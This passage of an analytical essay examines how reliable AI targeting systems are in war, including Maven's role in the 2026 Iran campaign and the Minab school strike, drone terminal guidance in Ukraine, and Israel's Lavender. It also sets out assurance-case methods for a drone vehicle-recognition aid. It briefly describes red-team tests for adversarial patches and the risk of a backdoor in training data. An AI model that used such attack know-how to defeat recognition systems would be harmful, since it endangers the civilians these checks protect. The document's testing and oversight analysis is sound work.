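Some of the largest published figures on AI in combat come from the American campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. According to War on the Rocks, Central Command used Claude through the Maven Smart System to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The same article cites Pentagon data for 13,000 strikes in 38 days. Officials confirmed using AI but did not name Maven, so its role became public partly through Katrina Manson's reporting, as she told Tech Policy Press.

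Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, said that AI tools could cut hours or days of work to seconds and that humans would always make the final decision to shoot, according to Newswav's *Congress calls for oversight following reports US military is using AI*. Neither statement is about the tools' accuracy. A planner can approve a thousand targets without having time to check the source of the information about each one.

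The totals also don't show the error rate. The Pentagon would report 13,000 strikes whether 130 of them (1 per cent) or 650 (5 per cent) hit the wrong object. The figures omit how many recommendations planners rejected, how many strikes involved AI and how many of the same targets planners would have chosen without it. Maven was less accurate than human analysts in the only public comparison, which predates the campaign.

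Outsiders are most likely to learn of an error when it kills many civilians. A missile strike that destroys an empty warehouse wrongly listed as a barracks may be recorded as a success.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Some other accounts put the death toll above 170. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March but apparently had not released its report by late November. Most of what is publicly known about its findings comes from anonymous officials.

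These officials attribute the strike to a series of failures. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and the main intelligence database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images showed walls separating the school from the compound by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings in 2018. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database. Planners later entered the site into Maven with its old classification, and it was among the recommended targets for the first day.

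The officials also said that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated information. Why they expected this is unclear. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with this work said the functions had already found some anomalies.

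Staff who specialise in preventing civilian harm did not review the site. Hegseth had cut these teams by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. A review was not mandatory, and nobody can say whether it would have identified the school.

The officials' account is evidence that the site passed through Maven and that some staff trusted the software to do a check it did not do. It does not show that a neural network misidentified the building, that Claude contributed to the error, or that the strike would not have happened without Maven. The building had been misclassified before the campaign began. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* calls AI's role in the strike unclear, but also reports that the site was on an AI-generated target list.

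Members of Congress have not settled the question either. Three senators asked for independent investigations, citing public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated data, but the material they released did not independently establish the failures (Gulf News, *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*). Senator Kirsten Gillibrand said there was "no reason to believe" that AI had been involved in targeting in Iran, but that she needed to know this for a fact (ABNA24, *US senator calls for stronger human oversight of military AI*). At a hearing on 16 September, witnesses warned that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*), but their warning was about the targeting process in general and does not establish what caused this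 strike.

United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime and that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

In October, Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report on the Iran school strike until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, but this would help only if officials declared the investigation complete. They still described it as ongoing, although people involved said it had been nearly finished for months.

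### Guided drones in Ukraine

The best-known claim that learned systems have succeeded in combat concerns small attack drones in Ukraine. A pilot normally steers such a drone by video until it hits, but jamming often cuts the radio link near the target. With learned terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen, and software tracks it and steers the drone the rest of the way without the link.

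Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drone attacks that succeeded from 10 to 20 per cent to about 70 to 80 per cent. A unit that had needed five to ten drones per hit would need fewer than 1.5 on average. The report did not give the number of flights behind these percentages, so nobody can calculate their uncertainty or check whether the two groups of drones faced similar jamming and targets. Russia does not appear to have published figures that would confirm or contradict them.

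Other estimates for drones without such guidance vary widely. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, of the British think tank RUSI, reported in February 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets. Jakub Jajcay, a volunteer who served with a Ukrainian drone team, wrote later that year that 43 per cent of his team's flights hit their intended target. When he included missions that the team declined because of weather, faults or jamming, the success rate was 20 to 30 per cent.

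The choice of denominator could explain much of the apparent improvement. Suppose a unit launches 100 guided drones. Forty are lost before the pilot can mark a target, and 45 of the remaining 60 hit. The guidance succeeds in 75 per cent of the attempts where the pilot uses it, but only 45 per cent of launches end in a hit. Comparing the 75 per cent with the hit rate for all launches of older drones would exaggerate the benefit.

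Terminal guidance probably helps, because a drone that can continue without its radio link should hit more often under jamming. But the hit rate mainly measures how well the software follows a target a person has chosen, so it is weak evidence about whether the software could tell a military truck from a civilian one by itself.

### Israel's Lavender system

One accuracy claim about identifying people comes with at least an outline of the sample behind it. The Israeli army's Lavender system used machine learning to rate how likely people in Gaza were to be militants, according to six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers whose account the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine published in April 2024. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 people. By their account, about two weeks into the war, staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred and judged that 90 per cent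 had links to Hamas. The army then approved widespread use of the system. Officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The army has not published the sample, so outsiders cannot settle the disagreement.

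If the officers' account is right, a 10 per cent error rate across 37,000 people would mean the system wrongly marked 3,700 of them. With 30 errors in a sample of 300, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be about 7 to 14 per cent, or roughly 2,600 to 5,200 people. These are estimates of how many people the system marked wrongly, not how many the army attacked.

Random selection makes this check better evidence than a collection of successful cases, but its result depends on what the checkers counted as correct. One officer told the magazine that the training data had included civil defence workers under a loose definition of "Hamas operative". If the checkers used the same definition, they would have counted some of the system's mistakes as correct. The sample also covered only people on the list, so it could not be used to estimate how many militants the system missed.

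Output figures are easier to obtain. According to Tech Brew, a former Israeli chief of staff said one of the army's systems could generate about 100 targets a day, whereas the army had previously produced about 50 a year. Like the totals from Iran, this figure measures speed.

### What an armed force would need to record

Operational use can count as evidence of reliability if an armed force records the whole process, including the decisions that did not lead to an attack.

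| Item | What to record | What it allows testers to calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Every output, with its score, time, place and source data | The total number of outputs, used or not |
| Human decision | The operator's own judgement beforehand, then acceptance or rejection, the reason and the time taken | How often people catch errors or reject good advice |
| Version | The model, its threshold and the date of each database it used | Whether results belong to the same system |
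| Outcome | What was there, as people outside the unit later confirm, or "unknown" | Error rates, with limits for missing cases |

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which staff accept 900 and reject 100. Investigators check a random sample of 200 accepted recommendations and find 10 wrong, which suggests about 45 errors among all 900. They also check every rejected recommendation and find that 60 were wrong and 40 were right. The system therefore made about 105 errors, an error rate of about 10.5 per cent. Staff caught about 57 per cent of these errors but also rejected 40 correct recommendations. An armed force that examined only the accepted recommendations would put the system's error rate at 5 per cent, because it would leave out the errors that staff caught.

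Rejected recommendations can also reveal a system's errors. The researcher Heidy Khlaaf told Democracy Now! of a case in which a language model mistook an Arabic word meaning "payment" for "payload", and people ended up on a target list before somebody caught the error. If staff delete such an entry, testers cannot count it or check whether the next version makes the same mistake. To estimate how many targets the system misses, investigators would also need to examine a random sample of places where it recommended nothing.

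The American armed forces may lack even the first item in the table. When asked about 2024 strikes in Iraq that reportedly involved AI and killed civilians, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether its forces had used AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has created a standard disclosure for intelligence products made with AI. Attaching that disclosure to the record of any later strike would let investigators trace the AI's contribution.

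Independent human judgements may become harder to record. A targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 envisages AI initiating actions while people monitor them, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI output. If operators see the machine's recommendation first, their agreement will be weaker evidence that the recommendation was right. When there is time to do so safely, an armed force could ask operators to judge a random sample of cases before they see the recommendation.

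These records would be sensitive, because an enemy could use them to find out which disguises work. An armed force can keep them secret and still give access to evaluators from outside the unit and the supplier. Evaluators would need to separate results by version. Palantir changed Maven after Minab, so strikes before and after the changes are evidence about different systems.

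## Combining the evidence into a case for or against use

No single kind of evidence described so far is enough to decide whether an armed force should use a system. Laboratory tests leave out the crew, proofs cover only what engineers can write as a formula, and field trials are small. An assurance case combines such results into one argument, which reviewers can try to refute.

### The parts of an assurance case

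An assurance case divides a top claim about a system in stated operating conditions into sub-claims, and divides those again until each is narrow enough for a test result or other evidence to support it. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) gives an example from software that decides whether small drones may fly. The top claim is that the drone can "safely complete its intended mission in the specified environmental conditions".

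The developer normally writes the case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) explains that reviewers should assume a system is unsafe unless the argument convinces them otherwise, so a missing test counts against the system.

*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the reasoning with a father who must decide whether a student called Tim may drive his son to a football game. The top claim is that Tim is a safe driver, and the evidence includes testimonials. A testimonial that mentions a minor accident missing from Tim's official record would contradict the sub-claim that he has had no accidents. The case also has a gap because it contains nothing about the condition of Tim's car.

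Engineers use the term "defeater" for a doubt that would undermine a claim. *Defeater Cards* (2026) describes one in the case for a small drone that must detect nearby aircraft while flying beyond its operator's sight. The argument assumed that several sensors would make up for one another's errors. But if the sensors are badly calibrated, combining them can amplify the errors they share. Whoever makes the case should record each defeater and then answer it with evidence, narrow the claim or withdraw it.

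Murugesan and colleagues also present parts of a larger case for ArduCopter, open-source software that flies small drones. DARPA funded the work to make software certification faster. The top claim is that the software is fit for purpose in its intended environment, where it flies autonomous surveillance missions. The sub-claims concern intent (the specified behaviour is what users need), correctness (the software behaves as specified) and innocuity (anything extra in the software does no unacceptable harm).

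The researchers translated each claim into an object, a property and an environment so that a logic program could check the argument. The program checks whether the top claim follows from the evidence and whether any defeater remains unanswered. In one check, it traced a failure to a security assessment that the case did not show as complete. Such checks could save reviewers a lot of tedious reading. But the program assumes the evidence is true, so it would not detect that testers had used the wrong camera. Murugesan and colleagues report positive feedback from people who write and review cases, but not how many real flaws the program found. ArduCopter is also conventional software, so its case does not have to deal with the lack of a specification, which is the hardest problem with neural networks.

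### The AMLAS method for learned components

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021), sets out a six-stage method for assuring the learned part of a system. The method combines a development process with templates for the argument.

1. Engineers decide which of the whole system's safety requirements the learned component must meet. They can ask less of it if a conventional component or a person will catch its errors, but they must allow for automation bias.

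2. They translate these requirements into quantities that testers can measure. In a driving example, identifying a pedestrian's position becomes a limit on the box the software draws, which may be at most 10 per cent larger than the smallest box that contains the whole person. For the drone aid, a requirement not to mislead the crew about civilian traffic could become a limit of 4 per cent false labels.

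3. They collect data that are relevant to the operating conditions, complete, accurate and balanced, and divide them into separate sets for development, internal tests and verification. Accurate labels can matter a great deal. In a medical study that Hawkins and colleagues cite, a model made 30 per cent fewer errors after three specialists settled the labels through adjudication instead of a majority vote.

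4. Developers train candidate networks, choose one and record the reasons for their decisions, including how they set the threshold.

5. People who are independent of the developers check every requirement by test or proof, using data that the developers have not seen.

6. Engineers install the network in the real system, predict what errors it will make and show that the system can tolerate them. They also arrange to monitor the assumptions behind the case, such as use only in daylight.

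At any stage after the first, the team may have to return to an earlier one. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the process to a car's emergency braking system and reports that this produces 34 evidence documents.

AMLAS organises evidence but does not set acceptable error rates. It takes those rates as given and assumes that engineers have correctly decided what the learned component must do, so the case for the whole system has to justify both. The method mainly covers networks that learn from labelled examples before they enter service, like the drone aid. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to systems that learn by trial and error, using the example of a vehicle that must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle.

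One of the guidance's examples shows why reviewers should question an argument even when it looks sound. A pedestrian detector cannot reach its required accuracy of 80 per cent in every frame, so the car uses the majority result from several frames. If the detector were right in 80 per cent of frames and its errors were independent, the majority of five frames would be right 94 per cent of the time. But a detector that misses a person in deep shadow will probably miss the same person in all five frames, and the majority result could then be right only about 80 per cent of the time. A reviewer should record the possibility of correlated errors as a defeater.

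### A case for the drone aid

The top claim for the drone aid could be that it helps a trained crew identify vehicles for reporting. The operating conditions are those given earlier for summer farmland in clear daylight. The table lists six sub-claims. Its numbers are illustrative, and commanders and their advisers would have to choose the real ones before testing began.

| Sub-claim | Result that supports it | Result that blocks release |
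|---|---|---|
| The aid misses few military vehicles | At most 38 misses among 500 | 39 or more misses |
| It raises few false alarms | At most 29 false labels among 1,000 civilian vehicles, and none among 299 ambulances | 30 or more false labels, or any ambulance labelled military |
| It works in each operating condition | It meets the 38-miss and 29-label limits separately in six combinations of altitude and sun height | It fails in a combination that crews cannot avoid |
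| It resists attack | After ten days with a captured aid, a red team finds no printed patch that cuts recall below 80% | The team finds one such patch that works repeatedly |
| Crews use it well | They reject at least 170 of 200 planted wrong labels and identify more vehicles correctly with the aid than without it | They reject fewer than 170, or do no better with the aid |
| Staff will notice if it gets worse | In a rehearsal, they detect a fall in recall to 70% within two weeks and withdraw the aid within a day | They miss the fall, or nobody has authority to withdraw the aid |

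If the vehicles are independent, meeting the limits in the first two rows supports, at 95 per cent confidence, the claims of at least 90 per cent recall and at most 4 per cent false labels. The tests are larger than the minimum so that a good aid seldom fails by chance. If testers used 103 military vehicles and allowed five misses, an aid with a true recall of 95 per cent would fail about four times in ten. With 500 vehicles and 38 misses allowed, it would fail less than once in 100.

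A result of 39 to 61 misses would neither establish 90 per cent recall nor rule it out. The aid could not be released, because the developer has to prove the claim, but a new and larger test might show whether it is true. With 62 or more misses, recall is very probably below 90 per cent, so engineers would need to change the network or narrow the conditions of use.

Testing each condition separately prevents a good average from hiding a bad result. An aid with 96 per cent recall in five combinations and 66 per cent in the sixth averages 91 per cent. Checking all six takes 3,000 independent military vehicles and 6,000 civilian ones. An armed force that cannot test that many should approve fewer conditions instead of pooling the results. If the aid fails only when the sun is low, for example, crews could switch it off in the early morning and evening.

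A single repeatable success by the red team is enough to reject the claim that the system resists attack, because an opponent who finds one patch that works can print it for every truck. If the red team fails, the result shows only that the system resisted a team with that skill, time and methods. The developers should also show where each training picture came from, because ten days of testing the finished network may not reveal a backdoor.

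To monitor the aid, staff could use other sources to check a random sample of 50 military vehicles each week and investigate if the aid missed ten or more. If recall were still 90 per cent, they would investigate needlessly about one week in 40. If recall had fallen to 70 per cent, they would have a 96 per cent chance of noticing in the first week. But if it had fallen only to 85 per cent, that chance would be about 21 per cent, so a gradual decline could go unnoticed for a month or more.

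A defeater can overturn a result that looks convincing. Suppose the aid misses the military vehicle in only 22 of the 500 views, but a reviewer finds that all 500 show the same 12 trucks on one range. The views are not independent, and the network may respond to something peculiar to those trucks. The developer would have to test other trucks in other places. If the aid then missed 80 of 500, the claim would fail.

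Small doubts also add up. An assessor who is 95 per cent sure of each of the six sub-claims may be only 70 per cent sure that all six are true, because six doubts of 5 per cent can total 30 per cent. Murugesan and colleagues consider positive evidence, negative evidence and remaining doubts, and argue against reducing confidence to a single number. Their approach is more informative for a commander, who may accept some doubt about monitoring but almost none about ambulances.

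### How good is good enough

In 2021, Dstl said it was still an open question how much assurance a given level of risk requires. Officials can choose from at least three standards, and each leads to different tests.

The simplest criterion is a fixed maximum failure rate. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) sets fixed limits for a system that detects intruding drones. In one zone, for example, detection performance must be above 80 per cent and delay below 50 milliseconds. A fixed limit is easy to check and hard for a supplier to reinterpret after a bad result.

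However, somebody has to justify the number, and a rate that is tolerable for one drone may not be tolerable for a fleet. If a drone passes 200 civilian vehicles a day and falsely labels 4 per cent of them, it produces eight false labels a day, and a hundred such drones produce 800. Dstl likewise notes that exposure grows with the number of systems and the time they operate. A limit on errors per vehicle passed therefore needs to be combined with a limit on total errors across the fleet.

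A second standard is to perform no worse than trained people. *Measuring Reliability*, part of a discussion tool that Dstl helped to create for British project teams, treats this as the minimum when AI replaces a person or an established method. The standard is easy to defend in public, since refusing an aid that does better than the person it replaces could lead to deaths. But showing that an aid is no worse takes many more cases than people might expect.

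No test can show that two error rates are exactly equal, so testers choose the largest shortfall they will tolerate, d, and try to rule it out. If people and the aid both have a true accuracy of p, the number of independent cases needed for each group is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

Here z₁ is 1.645 for a one-sided 5 per cent test, so an aid whose true shortfall is d has a 5 per cent chance of passing. The value of z₂ is 0.842 for 80 per cent power, so an aid as accurate as the people has an 80 per cent chance of passing. If p is 0.84, the accuracy of the human analysts in the Maven comparison, and d is 0.02, then n is about 4,160. Testers would need that many cases for the aid and the same number for the people.

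The number of pictures needed depends heavily on the tolerated shortfall in accuracy. Allowing 5 percentage points instead of 2 reduces it to about 665 per group. With a 2-point shortfall, about 985 per group are enough if the aid is actually better than the people, with a true accuracy of 86 per cent. Testers can also save effort by giving the aid and the people the same pictures. If exactly one of the two is right on 12 per cent of them, a 2-point shortfall requires about 1,860 pictures in total.

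The comparison with people also depends on who takes part and how they work. An analyst with ten minutes and several sources is harder to match than a tired one with 20 seconds. Testers should again compare misses and false alarms separately. Copies of the same network will also tend to fail on the same camouflaged truck, whereas people's mistakes vary.

British safety law uses another standard, under which whoever creates a risk must reduce it as far as reasonably practicable. In practice, they must adopt a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent. If C is the cost, B the value of the harm prevented and g the degree of disproportion officials will accept, they should adopt the precaution when

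C ≤ g × B

If an infrared camera would cost £3 million for the whole fleet and prevent harm valued at £1 million, officials would buy it if they had set g at 3 but not if they had set it at 2. This standard encourages improvement even after a system has passed its tests, and it favours cheap precautions, such as the physical button that the Navy team added to its boats.

The formula has two weaknesses in war. First, if every improvement were very expensive, the formula alone would permit a dangerous system, so British regulators usually combine it with an upper limit on risk. Second, officials may undervalue B, because the armed force pays for the precaution while many of the people the precaution would protect are foreign civilians with no part in the decision.

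An armed force can use all three standards for different decisions. Fixed limits suit errors that should almost never happen, such as labelling ambulances as military. Comparing the aid with people helps the force decide whether the aid should take over a task. Once an aid meets both standards, the force can use the test of reasonable practicability to decide which further precautions are worth adding.

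### When a label triggers a weapon

If the same aid triggered a weapon without anyone reviewing its labels, most of the case above would no longer be sufficient. If the aid mislabels 4 per cent of civilian vehicles and the crew rejects 80 per cent of these labels, the crew wrongly reports 8 of every 1,000 civilian vehicles. Without the crew's review, the weapon could attack all 40 that the aid mislabels.

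To get back to 8 errors per 1,000, the network's false-label rate would have to fall to a fifth of its former value. Even 8 per 1,000 would be far too high when each error is an attack. If officials set a limit of, for example, one attack per 10,000 civilian vehicles, the zero-failure rule would require a test on about 30,000 independent civilian vehicles without an error. Each operating condition approved separately would need its own test of that size. A force whose weapons encountered 10,000 civilian vehicles a day could meet the limit and still attack about one a day.

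A sub-claim about commanders would replace the one about crews. Commanders must know where civilians are likely to be and how long the weapon will search. Engineers would also have to show that the weapon stays within its area and time limits, stops when ordered to, and does not fire when its camera is faulty or conditions are unfamiliar. Conventional software could enforce several of these rules. *DesCert* (2022) describes an assurance case for an ArduCopter fail-safe component that is independent of the main control software.

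Monitoring after release would also be less useful if crews no longer reviewed the network's labels, because the labels they reject can reveal a fault before it causes harm. Without that review, the first sign of a fault may be a mistaken attack. An armed force could gather some evidence beforehand by running the network on a real mission without giving it control of the weapon, while people make the decisions. Hawkins and colleagues call a similar arrangement a shadow deployment.

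The evidence required would also depend on where the weapon is used. In a closed area of sea with almost no civilian boats, a small false-label rate might lead to few wrongful attacks, while the same rate in a town could lead to many deaths. An armed force could therefore have an adequate case for use at sea long before it had one for use in a town. In either place, the weapon would still need legal review and any senior approval that national rules require.

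### Objections and replies

Critics argue that people write assurance cases to persuade, and the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft supports them. In 2006 a fire destroyed a Nimrod over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave (2009), in *The Nimrod Review*, found that the safety case was full of errors and had "missed the key dangers". *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes his findings that the case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. Many of those involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the type had flown successfully for 30 years, so they looked for support for a conclusion they had already reached.

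One response is to reward people for finding defeaters. Dstl advises testers to look for negative evidence, and says that those who find none have probably not looked hard enough. A reviewer should therefore be suspicious of a case for the drone aid that lists no failures. Treating a system as unsafe until shown otherwise also helps, but only if the reviewer can refuse approval.

Independent review is another response, but it did not prevent the errors in the Nimrod case, where the company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. Reviewers therefore also need time, technical knowledge and the power to stop a release. According to Haddon-Cave's statement on the *Nimrod Review* (2009), the defence ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including an independent airworthiness authority and a new approach to safety cases. For learned systems, such an authority would need people who can examine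 training data as well as aircraft parts.

A related objection is that much of the evidence comes from the vendor, which is partly unavoidable because the vendor knows how it trained the network and which versions failed. In *AI and Defence*, a law firm's summary of a British handbook for AI practitioners, Whittaker expects vendors to provide evidence about the whole system as well as the model. The handbook includes templates for model cards, short documents that record a model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations. Reviewers can use these cards to decide what to check, but they still need to verify what the cards say.

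The buyer can verify the vendor's claims by repeating a sample of the tests with new data. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), like AMLAS, requires separate data for independent verification. If the vendor reported 22 misses among 500 vehicles and the buyer found 60 among another 500, chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference, and the buyer would have reason to doubt the vendor's other results too. Contracts need to secure access to the model and its records before the purchase, while the buyer can still choose another vendor.

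Others object that fighting will not stay within the operating conditions in a case. An opponent may attack at dusk, in snow or under nets because the aid works badly then. The answer is to plan for what happens outside the approved conditions. In one example from Hawkins and colleagues, a self-driving car hands control back to its driver when the light falls below an approved level. The drone aid could similarly hide its labels at dusk, and the crew would identify vehicles without it, as they did before it arrived.

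This works only when a person or instrument detects the change, and there may be no instrument that can detect a new type of net. Crews therefore need training on what the aid can miss, including practice at searching pictures in which it has labelled nothing. In an emergency, a commander may still decide to use the aid outside the conditions the case covers. The case cannot support that decision, but it lets the commander see which evidence is missing and record who accepted the risk.

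The objection about delay is harder to answer. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Defined Defence*, note that military equipment can take decades to procure, while AI models may need to change within days or hours. If every change required a complete new case, an opponent could alter its disguises faster than reviewers could approve the response. They propose incremental certification, in which engineers renew only the evidence affected by a change, but demonstrating it is a goal for 2027 to 2029.

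How much of a case needs renewal depends on what changed. Hawkins and colleagues require teams to repeat the deployment stage, including its integration tests, for every update. A plan for the drone aid might add the following.

| Change | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|
| New screen layout | Crew trial |
| New threshold | Misses and false alarms in every condition, and the crew trial if alarms become much more or less frequent |
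| New camera | Laboratory tests in every condition, attack tests and a short field trial |
| Retrained network | All tests of misses, false alarms and attack, and a crew trial if the pattern of errors changes |

Even a small retraining can affect every label, so the last row saves little testing. Monthly retraining would require 108,000 independent test vehicles a year at the sample sizes above, if testers replaced the pictures each time. An armed force could update less often, or limit an urgent update to the condition that prompted it. If a new kind of camouflage net defeats the aid, engineers could retrain the network and test it against that net at one altitude and sun height, with 500 military vehicles and 1,000 civilian ones. After the other checks in the table, crews would use the new version only in those conditions, and keep the approved version for all others until the remaining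 tests were complete.
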